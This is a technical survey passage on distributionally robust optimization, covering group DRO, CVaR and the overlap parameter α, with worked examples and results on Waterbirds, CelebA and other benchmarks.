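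Let $C$ stand for the unmeasured variables, known as confounders. Duchi and colleagues limit their influence with a parameter δ, the largest amount by which knowing $C$ can change the expected loss for an input:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X] - \mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X,C]\,\big| \le \delta.$$

For any test distribution over $X$ and $C$ with a share of at least α, replacing $\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X,C]$ with $R(X)$ changes the average loss by at most δ. The test distribution's input distribution belongs to the marginal set, so the test loss is at most the marginal worst case plus δ. The joint CVaR also bounds this loss for any δ, and is the tighter bound when δ is large.

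In the training method, a larger δ increases the penalty for spreading losses between neighbours. At δ = 0 this is the marginal method, and as δ grows without limit it becomes joint DRO, because each example keeps its own loss. In a simulation by Duchi and colleagues, worst-case losses were lowest when the assumed δ roughly matched the actual strength of the confounding, and ERM and joint DRO did worse. The user cannot tell from the data how strong an unrecorded influence is, and so has to choose δ from outside knowledge. If δ is too small, the true loss can exceed the bound.

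A user can also specify which variables may shift and which must keep the same distribution. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) use this approach to test a finished model in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. Their main example is a diagnostic model in a hospital where doctors order a blood test less often but the patients remain the same. The method finds the worst subpopulation of share α whose mix of patients matches the full dataset, by taking the worst share α within each type of patient.

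Suppose half the patients are young and half old, and doctors order the test for half of each group. The expected losses are 0.1 for young patients with the test, 0.2 for young patients without it, 0.3 for old patients with it and 0.6 for old patients without it. At α = 0.5, the worst half of all patients is the old patients, with an average loss of 0.45. If the age mix must stay fixed, the worst half is everyone without the test, with an average loss of 0.4. The 0.4 figure measures the effect of losing the test, whereas the 0.45 figure mixes that effect with the effect of age.

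Subbaswamy and colleagues saw the same contrast with a real diagnostic model and a subpopulation share of 0.6. The ages in the worst case differed substantially from those in the data when all the inputs could shift, but not when only test ordering could. The protection depends on choosing the right variables, because an evaluation that holds age fixed doesn't show how the model would perform at a hospital with older patients. If all the data come from an emergency department, no choice of variables can show how a model would perform in an intensive care unit, because some events in intensive care never occur in the emergency department.

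### Mixtures of labelled groups

Group DRO relies on people to name the groups in advance. Sagawa and colleagues form a group for every combination of the correct label and an irrelevant attribute, such as water birds on land. The set contains every mixture of these groups:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_g q_g P_g : q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g = 1\Big\}.$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$ and $q_g$ is the group's share at test time. The formula contains neither the groups' training shares nor α, but group DRO is still a special case of the capped set that Oren and colleagues use for topics. If α is no larger than the smallest group's training share, any group can make up 100% of the test distribution, so every mixture is possible and lowering α further changes nothing.

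In Waterbirds, where water birds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, the capped set equals the group DRO set when α is 0.0117 or less. At α = 0.2, water birds on land can make up at most 5.8% of the test data and land birds on water at most 19.2%. The two common groups must therefore make up at least 75%, even if the model makes mistakes only on the rare ones.

A cap can still be useful. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, point out that a few outlier groups can dominate group DRO, particularly if an algorithm created the groups. They give every group the same maximum weight, so the objective becomes the average loss over the groups with the highest losses, which make up a chosen fraction of all groups. With 20 groups and a fraction of 0.2, the objective is the average loss over the worst four, and one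 corrupted group gets a weight of at most a quarter. This fraction has the same role as α but ignores the groups' sizes. With the four Waterbirds groups and a fraction of 0.5, water birds on land can get a weight of 50%, while an ordinary cap at α = 0.5 would limit them to 2.3%. If each example is its own group, the method reduces to ordinary CVaR.

Group DRO needs more information than any of the previous designs. It requires group labels for both the training and validation examples, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) points out that it also assigns each example to exactly one group, which leaves no way to express doubt about which group an example belongs to.

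In one test on CelebA, group DRO kept most of its advantage over ERM when the groups were mildly wrong. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender, the misleading attribute, with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling, which gave 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the right groups and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is closely related to gender, so the new groups still mostly separated the original four.

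Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, tested groups that hid the problem. Their argument starts from an irrelevant feature $S$ that takes the values 0 and 1 equally often in each of two groups. The proportion of examples with label 0 is as follows:

| | When S = 0 | When S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 50% | 0% |
| Second group | 100% | 50% |

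In both groups, label 0 is 50 percentage points more common when $S = 0$. Any mixture of the groups has the same gap, so no choice of group weights can remove the misleading correlation.

On CelebA, Zhou and colleagues divided the training images into two groups, one with no blond men and the other with no blond women. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the four original groups fell from 86.1% with the right groups to 42.9%, while ERM scored 40.1%. A version with a cap of α = 0.2 reached 46.0%.

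These groups were deliberately unhelpful, but a less artificial test on offensive tweets also gave poor results. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tweets into eight clusters by meaning, and group DRO with the cap scored 34.5% on the worst group, compared with 34.3% for ERM. Clusters that look sensible may therefore have little to do with where a model fails, which is also a risk for topic CVaR.

### Shifts within groups

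Zhou and colleagues relax group DRO's assumption of fixed groups by adding a second cap. The first, α, limits each group's share, and the second, β, limits how much more common an example can become within its group. If each group's share can rise by a factor of 1/α and each example's share of its group by 1/β, an example can become up to 1/(αβ) times as common overall. With the values they used for the unhelpful groups on CelebA, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the factor is 50. The set can therefore include subpopulations that make up only 2% of the training data, although its α is 0.2.

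To avoid selecting only the hardest tenth of every group, they also give each example a minimum weight within its group. This minimum uses more of the available weight in a large group than in a small one. With β = 0.1, about 9.9% of the examples can reach the maximum weight in a group with 1% of the data, but only 5.3% can in a group with half of it. A hidden minority is likely to be among the small set of high-loss examples in a large group.

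On CelebA with the unhelpful groups, this method raised worst-group accuracy to 82.9% but lowered average accuracy to 89.3%, from 95.8% for group DRO. With the tweet clusters, it raised worst-group accuracy to 45.1% and lowered average accuracy from 79.6% to 70.7%. These experiments still used some knowledge of the groups, because Zhou and colleagues chose among models using validation data with the right group labels.

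Even with two caps, the set contains only reweightings of the training data. If no blond man in the training data wears glasses, a test population of blond men with glasses has a true overlap of zero, and no positive α brings it into the set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* addresses this case by letting the examples change as well as their weights. Its set allows any mixture of the groups, as in group DRO, and also lets each group's distribution shift by a limited Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another.

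The method measures distance in the network's last internal representation, the input to its final layer. For each training image, it searches nearby points in that representation for the one with the highest loss, keeping the label fixed, and then minimises the worst group's average loss over these points. The largest permitted movement is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, since a small sample is less likely to represent its group well. In Waterbirds, the 56 images of water birds on land can move about eight times as far as the 3,498 images of land birds on land. At $\varepsilon = 0$ nothing moves, so the method is the same as group DRO.

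The experiments changed the smallest group between training and testing in three datasets. CMNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and change to the smallest group | Group DRO, original data | Group DRO, changed group | Hierarchical set, original data | Hierarchical set, changed group |
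|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST: digits rotated by 90° in testing | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds: waterfowl in training, seabirds in testing | 90.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 93.7% |
| CelebA: no glasses in training, glasses in testing | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

The clearest gain is on CelebA, at 12.3 percentage points. On CMNIST, group DRO's results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 8.2 points) that the difference is weak evidence. Scores appear to improve on the changed Waterbirds data because the original data label three species of land bird as water birds, and the changed version corrects this. With corrected labels and no other change, group DRO scored 94.1% and the hierarchical set 95.1%, so the change of species did reduce both scores. The two methods' average accuracies on the changed data differed by at most 1.1 points, so the extra protection had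 little effect on average accuracy.

The hierarchical set still lost 18.3 points on CelebA when the men in the test images wore glasses. Its guarantee covers only changes that are small in the network's representation, and someone has to choose ε before seeing the change. It also relies on correct group labels, because the permitted movement depends on the size of each group.

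## How does lowering the overlap parameter move average and worst-case loss?

Once the designer has chosen the units to which the cap applies, α alone controls the size of the uncertainty set. Suppose that data are unlimited, so that the training distribution is known exactly and every change in performance comes from the objective. (With limited data, a small α also makes the worst-case loss harder to estimate, which is a separate cost.)

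### What nesting guarantees

Lowering α adds distributions to the set without removing any. Worst-case loss is the maximum over this set, so a fixed model's worst-case loss can only rise or stay the same as α falls. The same is true of the lowest worst-case loss that any model can achieve.

If losses are never negative, the average loss limits the worst-case loss on both sides:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;\le\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell].$$

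The first inequality holds because the training distribution belongs to every set, and the second because no example can become more than 1/α times as common. The CVaR equals the lower bound when every example has the same loss. It equals the upper bound when at least a fraction 1 − α of the losses are zero, as *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) shows. For example, the earlier model reaches the upper bound at α = 0.1, with an error rate of 5% on average and 50% in the worst case.

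The bounds also limit how much DRO can raise the average loss. The DRO model's average loss is at most its CVaR. Its CVaR is at most the ERM model's CVaR, which is at most 1/α times the ERM model's average loss. Training with DRO at α = 0.5 can therefore at most double the average loss relative to ERM.

### What nesting does not guarantee

ERM has the lowest average loss by definition, so the DRO model's average loss cannot be lower. As α falls, the DRO model's average loss can rise, return to its minimum and rise again, and nesting does not rule this out.

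The reason is that when α is just below 1, the worst-case distribution can remove only a little probability, and it removes it from the examples with the lowest losses. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that as 1/α increases from 1, the worst-case loss initially grows at a rate equal to the average loss minus the lowest loss. For the three topics in the earlier example, this rate is 35 − 30 = 5, the coefficient in the formula 30 + 5/α. A model can reduce this difference by doing worse on its best examples, without improving on its worst ones.

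An inventory problem from the same paper shows the effect. A shop orders stock before it knows the demand. It pays 2 per unit, sells at 10 and loses another 4 for each unit of demand it cannot meet. Most of the 100 simulated demands are small, but a few are very large. Ordering 24 units gives the lowest average cost. With the density ratio capped at 1.45 (α of about 0.69), the DRO order is 18. The smaller order reduces the shop's largest profits, which narrows the gap between the average and the best case. But whenever demand is at least 24, the shop is 72 worse off than if it had ordered 24, so the worst outcomes become worse.

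As α approaches 0, only the largest possible cost matters. In this problem, that cost comes from very high demand, so the order must eventually rise above 24. As the order rises from 18, it passes through 24 again, where the average cost is at its minimum. Some value of α below 0.69 therefore gives a lower average cost than α = 0.69.

A higher average loss need not mean lower accuracy either. Suppose one classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on 90% of examples and 0.4 on the rest, while another gives it 0.51 on every example. In a task with two labels, the first has an accuracy of 90% and an average log loss of 0.10, and the second has an accuracy of 100% and an average log loss of 0.67. At α = 0.1 their worst-case losses are 0.92 and 0.67, so DRO selects the second. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 would then raise both the average loss and the accuracy.

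### A worked example with two values

Suppose 90% of the data equal 0 and 10% equal 1, and the model is a single number θ with squared loss. The loss is θ² on the majority and (1 − θ)² on the minority.

As long as θ is below 0.5, the minority has the higher loss. The worst-case distribution therefore raises the minority's share from 0.1 to $w = 0.1/\alpha$, or to 1 if α is 0.1 or less. For $w$ up to 1, the worst-case loss is

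$$w(1-\theta)^2 + (1-w)\theta^2,$$

which is lowest at θ = w. If $w$ exceeds 0.5, the formula would put θ above 0.5, but there the majority has the higher loss and becomes the worst case. The best choice is then exactly 0.5, where the two losses are equal. The solution is

$$\theta_\alpha = \min\left(\frac{0.1}{\alpha},\ 0.5\right).$$

| α | θ | Average loss | Minority loss | Majority loss | Worst-case loss at this α |
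|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 and below | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduces the minority's loss by 0.17 and raises the average loss by only 0.01. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the minority's loss by another 0.28 but raises the average by 0.08, so the minority's loss falls by 3.5 units for each unit the average rises. Between 0.25 and 0.2, it falls by only about 1.6 units for each unit the average rises.

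This pattern arises because the average loss, 0.09 + (θ − 0.1)², is flat at the ERM solution, so a small step towards the minority's minimum barely raises it. The same step lowers the minority's loss by much more, because that loss is steep at the ERM solution. The same holds for any smooth loss, provided the minority's loss is not already at its minimum.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove a related result for DRO with a smooth divergence penalty. A small amount of robustness reduces the variance of the reward by almost an order of magnitude more than it reduces the expected reward. In a portfolio problem with ten assets, one setting cut the estimated variance by 42% and expected utility by 0.07%. Their theory does not cover large amounts of robustness, but in their experiments with large amounts, the expected reward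 fell faster and the variance hardly improved.

However, even the first gains in robustness can substantially reduce average performance. In the inventory problem, a chi-squared uncertainty set reduced the standard deviation of the cost by about 10% but cut the expected profit by 22%, from 13.2 to 10.3. The theory assumes a smooth reward, whereas the inventory cost has a corner where the order equals demand.

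A corner can also make the solution jump. In the earlier example where 90% of people want −1, 10% want +1 and the loss is the absolute distance, DRO keeps θ at −1 for every α above 0.2. Below 0.2 it moves straight to 0, which halves the minority's loss but makes the average five times as high. No value of α reliably selects a compromise between these two solutions. (At exactly 0.2, every θ from −1 to 0 is equally good.)

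### Why the curve stops at 0.2

In the squared-loss example, DRO provides all the protection it can at α = 0.2, twice the minority's 10% share of the data, and lowering α further has no effect. The minority needs a weight of only one half in the objective to pull θ to 0.5. It can have that weight at α = 0.2, because the minority and an equal amount of majority data together make up 20% of the data. At θ = 0.5 both groups have the same loss, so no change in their proportions can raise the expected loss.

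Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, prove a general version for classifiers that output probabilities. It covers the log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. If there are $K$ possible labels, the critical share is

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} = K\;\mathbb{E}_X\left[\min_y\, p(y\mid X)\right].$$

The term inside the brackets is the probability of the least likely label for an input. If every label has some chance of occurring, a subpopulation can contain equal amounts of each label at every input, and the formula gives the largest share of the population that such a balanced subpopulation can make up. Within it, the input provides no information about the label, so the best prediction gives every label a probability of 1/K. That prediction has the same loss on every example, so no other subpopulation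 can increase its loss. At or below the critical share, DRO therefore makes this prediction for every input.

With two labels of probability 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, as in the worked example. It also gives 0.2 if the input identifies the correct label perfectly but annotators record the wrong one 10% of the time. A classifier trained at α = 0.1 would then ignore its inputs, although an ordinary classifier could find the correct label every time. The result applies to sets in which inputs and labels can shift together. If only the inputs can shift, the uninformative prediction has no such advantage.

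### The two ends of the range

Duchi and Namkoong work out both limits of α for data that mix several hidden groups. In their first case, each group $v$ has its own mean $\theta_v$ and population share $p_v$, and all groups have the same normally distributed noise. The model estimates one value for everyone with squared loss. At α = 1 the solution is the weighted average $\sum_v p_v\theta_v$. As α approaches 0, it tends to the minimax solution, the point that minimises the greatest distance to any group mean.

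If the group means are 0, 1 and 10, with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, lowering α moves the solution from 1.3 towards the minimax solution, 5. The squared distance to the smallest group's mean falls from about 76 towards 25, while for the largest group it rises from about 1.7 towards 25. The minimax solution does not depend on the groups' shares or on the group at 1. In the two-value example, the solution reached its limit at α = 0.2, but here it generally only approaches the limit because normal noise has no maximum.

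DRO reaches this limit without group labels, but the result depends on the groups having equal noise. If one group had noisier data, almost all of the largest losses would come from that group. The estimate would then move towards that group's mean as α approached 0, even if another point had a lower worst-group loss.

The second case is linear regression, where each group has its own coefficients, its own spread of inputs and its own noise. At α = 1 the solution is ordinary least squares. If the inputs vary in the same way in every group, its coefficients are the weighted average of the groups' coefficients. As α approaches 0, the solution tends to the coefficients that minimise

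$$\max_v\left\{(\theta-\theta_v)^\top\Sigma_v(\theta-\theta_v)+\sigma_v^2\right\},$$

where $\Sigma_v$ is the covariance of the inputs in group $v$ and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of its noise. The first term is the error due to wrong coefficients, and the second is the error that would remain with the right ones.

The second term can decide the outcome. For example, suppose two groups have one input of variance 1, slopes of 0 and 1, and noise variances of 1 and 3, respectively. At θ = 1, the second group has an expected squared error of 3, which no slope can reduce, and the first has an error of 2. The limit is therefore θ = 1, the best slope for the noisier group, whatever that group's share. The same problem arises with the high-entropy topics in language modelling, where the raw loss favours the group that is hardest to predict.

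### When there is no trade-off

Average and worst-case performance do not conflict if a single model has the lowest CVaR at every α. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) points out that the exact measure of risk matters much less when one choice's CVaR is at least as good as another's at every α, a condition known as second-order stochastic dominance. When neither choice dominates, it suggests plotting each one's CVaR against α to see where the better choice changes.

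Duchi and Namkoong give a case in which such a model exists. Suppose that a linear model is well-specified, which means that some coefficients $\theta_\star$ describe the true relation, and that the labels follow

$$Y = X^\top\theta_\star + \varepsilon.$$

Suppose also that for every input the noise ε has a symmetric distribution with a single peak at zero. With any other coefficients, the model's error is the noise plus a shift that depends only on the input. Among all intervals of a given width, the one centred on zero is most likely to contain the noise, so any shift makes large errors more likely. The true coefficients therefore minimise the probability that the error exceeds any given size, and they minimise the CVaR at every α.

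The worst-case loss still rises as α falls. If the noise is normal with a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 1 over the whole population and about 4.4 over the worst 10%. But no other linear model does better on that 10%, so DRO and ERM choose the same coefficients. They also choose the same coefficients when inputs and labels are jointly normal with mean zero. The errors of any linear model are then normal with mean zero, so the model whose errors have the smallest variance has the lowest worst-case loss at every α.

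The two-value example is also well-specified in the sense that θ can equal its mean, 0.1. But the noise around that mean is heavily skewed, at −0.1 for 90% of the data and +0.9 for the other 10%, and this asymmetry moves the worst-case solution away from the mean as α falls.

Symmetry is unnecessary if only the inputs can shift and the model is flexible enough to give the true probability of each label for every input. These probabilities minimise the expected log loss or Brier score at each input, so they also minimise it for any mix of inputs. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) similarly proves that one classifier gives every group its lowest possible loss if the label does not depend on group membership once the input is known. The groups can still have different losses, because some may be harder to predict than others.

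Whether real models meet this condition is disputed. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) argues that large modern models are expressive enough to meet it approximately, in which case ordinary training suffices for shifts in the inputs. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) in effect argues that even flexible models can be misspecified in practice, and then it matters which inputs receive the most weight. In the earlier regression example, any line through the origin is a compromise between the minority's downward trend and the majority's upward one, but a model that predicts the absolute value of the input fits both, which removes the conflict if only the inputs shift.

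### Mixing average and worst-case loss

A second way to set the trade-off is to hold α fixed and give the average loss a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha.$$

This is the objective from the earlier set in which every example keeps a minimum weight, with λ as that minimum. A test distribution in the set is a mixture $\lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, where $Q$ belongs to the α set. Its density ratio is λ plus (1 − λ) times the ratio for $Q$, which lies between 0 and 1/α, so

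$$\lambda \;\le\; L(x) \;\le\; \lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{\alpha}.$$

Conversely, if λ is below 1, subtracting λ from any ratio in this range and dividing by 1 − λ gives a ratio that the α set allows, so the two descriptions are equivalent. At α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the ratio lies between 0.5 and 5.5. A group with 10% of the training data can therefore make up at most 55% of the test data.

In the two-value example with α = 0.1, the minority's weight in this objective is 0.1λ + (1 − λ) = 1 − 0.9λ as long as θ is below 0.5. Setting λ ≈ 0.89 gives θ = 0.2, the same solution as α = 0.5 without mixing, and λ ≈ 0.67 gives θ = 0.4, the same as α = 0.25 without mixing. When λ is about 0.56 or less, θ stays at 0.5. Changing λ and changing α trace the same curve here, but they can trace different curves in models with more than one parameter.

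The advantage of changing λ rather than α is that the two quantities in the objective stay the same and only their weights change. As λ falls, the average loss of the solution cannot fall and its CVaR at the chosen α cannot rise. Suppose a smaller λ produced a model with a lower average loss. That model would need to have a higher CVaR, because otherwise it would have been the better choice at the larger λ. But putting more weight on the CVaR cannot favour a model with a higher CVaR. In the inventory problem, mixing the average with the worst 10% of costs moves the order up from 24, which reduces the largest costs, whereas α = 0.69 alone moved it down to 18.

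Even a small λ can prevent needless losses. CVaR does not depend on how far losses fall below its threshold, so two models can have the same CVaR even if one is worse for everyone outside the worst-off part. Martinez and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every example a small minimum weight. On Adult, a dataset of census records often used to predict income, their method matched the worst-group loss of ordinary DRO and had a lower loss on the rest of the population, especially when the protected groups were small.

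## When does lowering the overlap parameter change nothing?

In most of the examples so far, average and worst-case loss favour different models, and the choice between them depends on α. In classification, the two losses can favour the same model at every α. This happens if performance is measured by the number of mistakes and the test population can be any sufficiently large set of examples. It also happens, for a different reason, if a network fits every training example.

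### Counting mistakes

Under the zero-one loss, the worst test distribution contains as many mistakes as the cap allows. If a classifier has an error rate of $e$, its mistakes can become up to 1/α times as common, so they can fill a share $e/\alpha$ of the test distribution, or all of it if $e/\alpha$ exceeds 1:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

This formula depends on the classifier only through its error rate. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses the formula to prove that among deterministic classifiers, which always give the same input the same answer, the one with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR at every α.

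A model with 90% accuracy has a worst-case error rate of 20% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0.2. At α = 0.1 the rate is 100%, because the worst tenth of the data consists entirely of mistakes. For a model with 85% accuracy, the rates are 30%, 75% and 100%. Lowering α never reverses the order of the two models. It widens the gap between them until the worse model reaches 100%, and once both reach 100% their CVaR is the same.

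Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved the corresponding result for divergence balls. The chi-squared ball shows why it holds. All mistakes have the same loss, so the worst distribution makes them all more common by the same factor, since an uneven increase would use up more of the radius for the same loss. Solving for that factor gives a worst-case error rate of

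$$e + \sqrt{2\rho\,e(1-e)},$$

until it reaches 1 at $e = 1/(1+2\rho)$. This also rises with $e$. At ρ = 0.5, an average error rate of 5% becomes about 27% and one of 10% becomes 40%.

The result affects model selection as well as training. Hu and colleagues point out that choosing the regularisation strength with the lowest worst-case zero-one loss also gives the lowest ordinary error.

### Training with a different loss

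The zero-one loss changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise, so training normally uses a smoother surrogate loss, such as the log loss. DRO with a surrogate can select a different classifier from ERM. But if the two classifiers are evaluated by the CVaR of the zero-one loss, the DRO classifier can do better than the ERM classifier only by making fewer mistakes overall.

With unlimited data and a completely flexible model, the predicted labels stay the same. Suppose label 0 has a probability of 0.7 for some input, but DRO favours label 1. Examples of that input with label 0 would then have the higher loss, so the worst-case distribution would give label 0 a share of at least 0.7. The best response to that distribution is to favour label 0, which contradicts the assumption. DRO can therefore make the classifier less confident, and can even bring the labels to a tie, as it does below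 the critical share in the previous section, but it cannot make the classifier favour the less likely label. Hu and colleagues prove this for divergence balls and a broad class of surrogates that includes the log loss.

Real models are less flexible, so the choice of loss can matter. Hu and colleagues show that in binary classification, DRO over a divergence ball amounts to ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises badly wrong predictions more heavily. CVaR has the same structure, since once the threshold η stops changing, its dual form is the average of $(\ell-\eta)_+/\alpha$ plus a constant. A steeper loss can change the compromises a simple model makes, but it also gives outliers more influence.

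They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.5, which contains every subpopulation with at least 61% of the data. In all 12 comparisons, DRO's steeper loss led to a higher average error rate than ERM. By their theorem, DRO's worst-case error rate over the ball cannot have been lower than ERM's either.

### Restricting the set

The collapse requires a test distribution that can give extra weight to individual mistakes. If the cap applies to whole topics or labelled groups, giving more weight to a mistake also gives more weight to the rest of its group, so the worst-case error rate depends on which groups contain the mistakes.

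Consider again a population with groups of 90% and 10%:

| Accuracy on the large and small groups | Average error | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 50% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 96% and 86% | 5% | 50% | 14% |
| 93% and 93% | 7% | 70% | 7% |

The last model does best on the worst-off group but has the worst CVaR, because it makes the most mistakes overall. When CVaR over arbitrary examples is used to measure accuracy, it therefore penalises a model that gives up some average accuracy to help a small group.

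Hu and colleagues tested a restricted set in which only the class proportions could change. The table gives error rates for three of their datasets. "Worst case" means the worst mix of classes within the ball.

| Dataset | ERM: average, worst case | Unrestricted DRO: average, worst case | Restricted DRO: average, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3%, 30.4% | 15.4%, 30.4% | 18.7%, 19.1% |
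| Letter | 14.3%, 36.6% | 15.2%, 34.7% | 19.3%, 22.5% |
| Satimage | 25.2%, 39.5% | 30.8%, 47.9% | 32.2%, 39.6% |

Restricted DRO had a lower worst-case error than ERM on all eight datasets except Satimage. It usually had a higher average error, so restricting the set restored the trade-off.

Limiting the shift to the inputs does not avoid the zero-one result when each input has only one possible label, because the marginal and joint sets then give the same worst case. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) allows only shifts that a few parameters can describe, partly because the worst 20% can be an implausible population, such as one where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick one.

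### Randomising the classifier

*Boosted CVaR Classification* keeps the unrestricted set but uses a classifier that draws one of several models at random for each prediction. An example's loss is then its probability of being misclassified, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so CVaR no longer follows directly from average error.

Take five models, each with 90% accuracy, and suppose that at least four of them are right on every example. If each model is equally likely to be drawn, no example has more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer. The error rate in the worst tenth is therefore 0.2, compared with 1 for any of the five models alone. The average error is still 10%, but it is spread over half of the examples. (A majority vote of these five models would always be right, so drawing one at random is not the best use of them. The example shows only that randomising can beat a single model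 of the same average accuracy.)

Zhai and colleagues prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error. As the previous section showed, the CVaR is at most the average error divided by α, and here it can't exceed 1 either. A deterministic classifier's CVaR always equals the smaller of these two limits, while a randomised classifier's can be lower than both, provided its models make different mistakes.

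To find such models, they use boosting, which trains models in sequence and concentrates each new one on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Given a collection of models, the probabilities that minimise CVaR solve a linear programme. The dual problem is to find example weights, each at most $1/(\alpha n)$, that maximise the lowest weighted error of any model in the collection. In the example with five models, these weights at α = 0.1 are spread evenly over the five sets of mistakes, so each model has a weighted error of 0.2, the same as the CVaR.

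This pair of problems is a version of LPBoost, an older boosting algorithm. Each round of training finds the hardest weights, fits an ordinary model to the weighted data and adds it to the collection. If the learner can always find a model with a weighted error of at most $g$, a regularised form of the algorithm can bring the CVaR on the training data as close to $g$ as desired.

LPBoost needs a new set of models for each α. To avoid this, Zhai and colleagues train one set using weights that grow exponentially with past mistakes on each example and do not depend on α. They then find the best probabilities for each α by solving a linear programme on validation data, so changing α requires no retraining. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, this gave almost the same CVaR as training a separate set for each α.

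They also tested the shortcut on COMPAS (criminal records used to predict reoffending), CelebA and CIFAR-100. They trained 50 or 100 models per dataset and repeated each experiment five times. At large α, almost all the probability went to the first model, which came from ERM, so the CVaR was close to ERM's. At small α, the CVaR was much lower than ERM's on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the average error was mostly between that of ERM and that of an equal mixture of the models. The shortcut did better on the worst part of the data by giving up accuracy elsewhere. With 30 models, training took three to six times as long as ERM.

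A person who can apply repeatedly can exploit a randomised decision. Zhai and colleagues, who leave this problem open, give the example of someone who keeps applying for a credit card until the system approves it. If each application has an independent 20% chance of being wrongly approved, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts is 67%.

### Networks that fit every training example

The zero-one result concerns the performance measure, but a large neural network can make α irrelevant during training even with a smooth loss. If the network has zero loss on every training example, its loss is zero under every weighting, so it minimises both the average loss and the CVaR at every α. It can still fail on new examples from a small group.

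Sagawa and colleagues found this with group DRO, which corresponds to a cap on groups when α is no larger than the smallest group's share. With standard training, both ERM and group DRO reached at least 99% accuracy on every group in the training data. The table gives their worst-group test accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds: ERM, group DRO | CelebA: ERM, group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
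| Standard | 60.0%, 76.9% | 41.1%, 41.1% | 65.7%, 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3%, 84.6% | 37.8%, 86.7% | no benefit from a stronger penalty |
| Early stopping | 6.7%, 86.0% | 25.0%, 88.3% | 66.0%, 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO had no advantage on CelebA, almost none on MultiNLI and some on Waterbirds. A penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size, or stopping after a few passes through the data, kept the networks from fitting all the training data. ERM then fitted the small groups poorly. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, its worst-group training accuracy was only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularisation thus led the two methods to different trade-offs. With early stopping, the average test accuracy of group DRO was 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points below that of ERM.

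Small groups also have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. For group DRO with the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

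### Why the weights can disappear from the final model

Usually more than one network can fit the training data perfectly. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that reweighting often does not steer training towards a better one. Their analysis covers any method that gives each example a weight at every training step, including DRO methods whose weights change during training.

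For a linear model with squared loss, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of every training input to the parameters. The example weights change only the multiples. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1, 1) with label 2, and all three parameters start at zero. The second and third parameters stay equal throughout training, so the only perfect fit that training can reach is (1, 1, 1). Other parameters, such as (1, 2, 0), fit the data equally well, but gradient descent can't reach them under any weighting. In general, if the training inputs are linearly independent, every reweighting method that reaches zero training loss from the same starting point ends at the same model as ERM.

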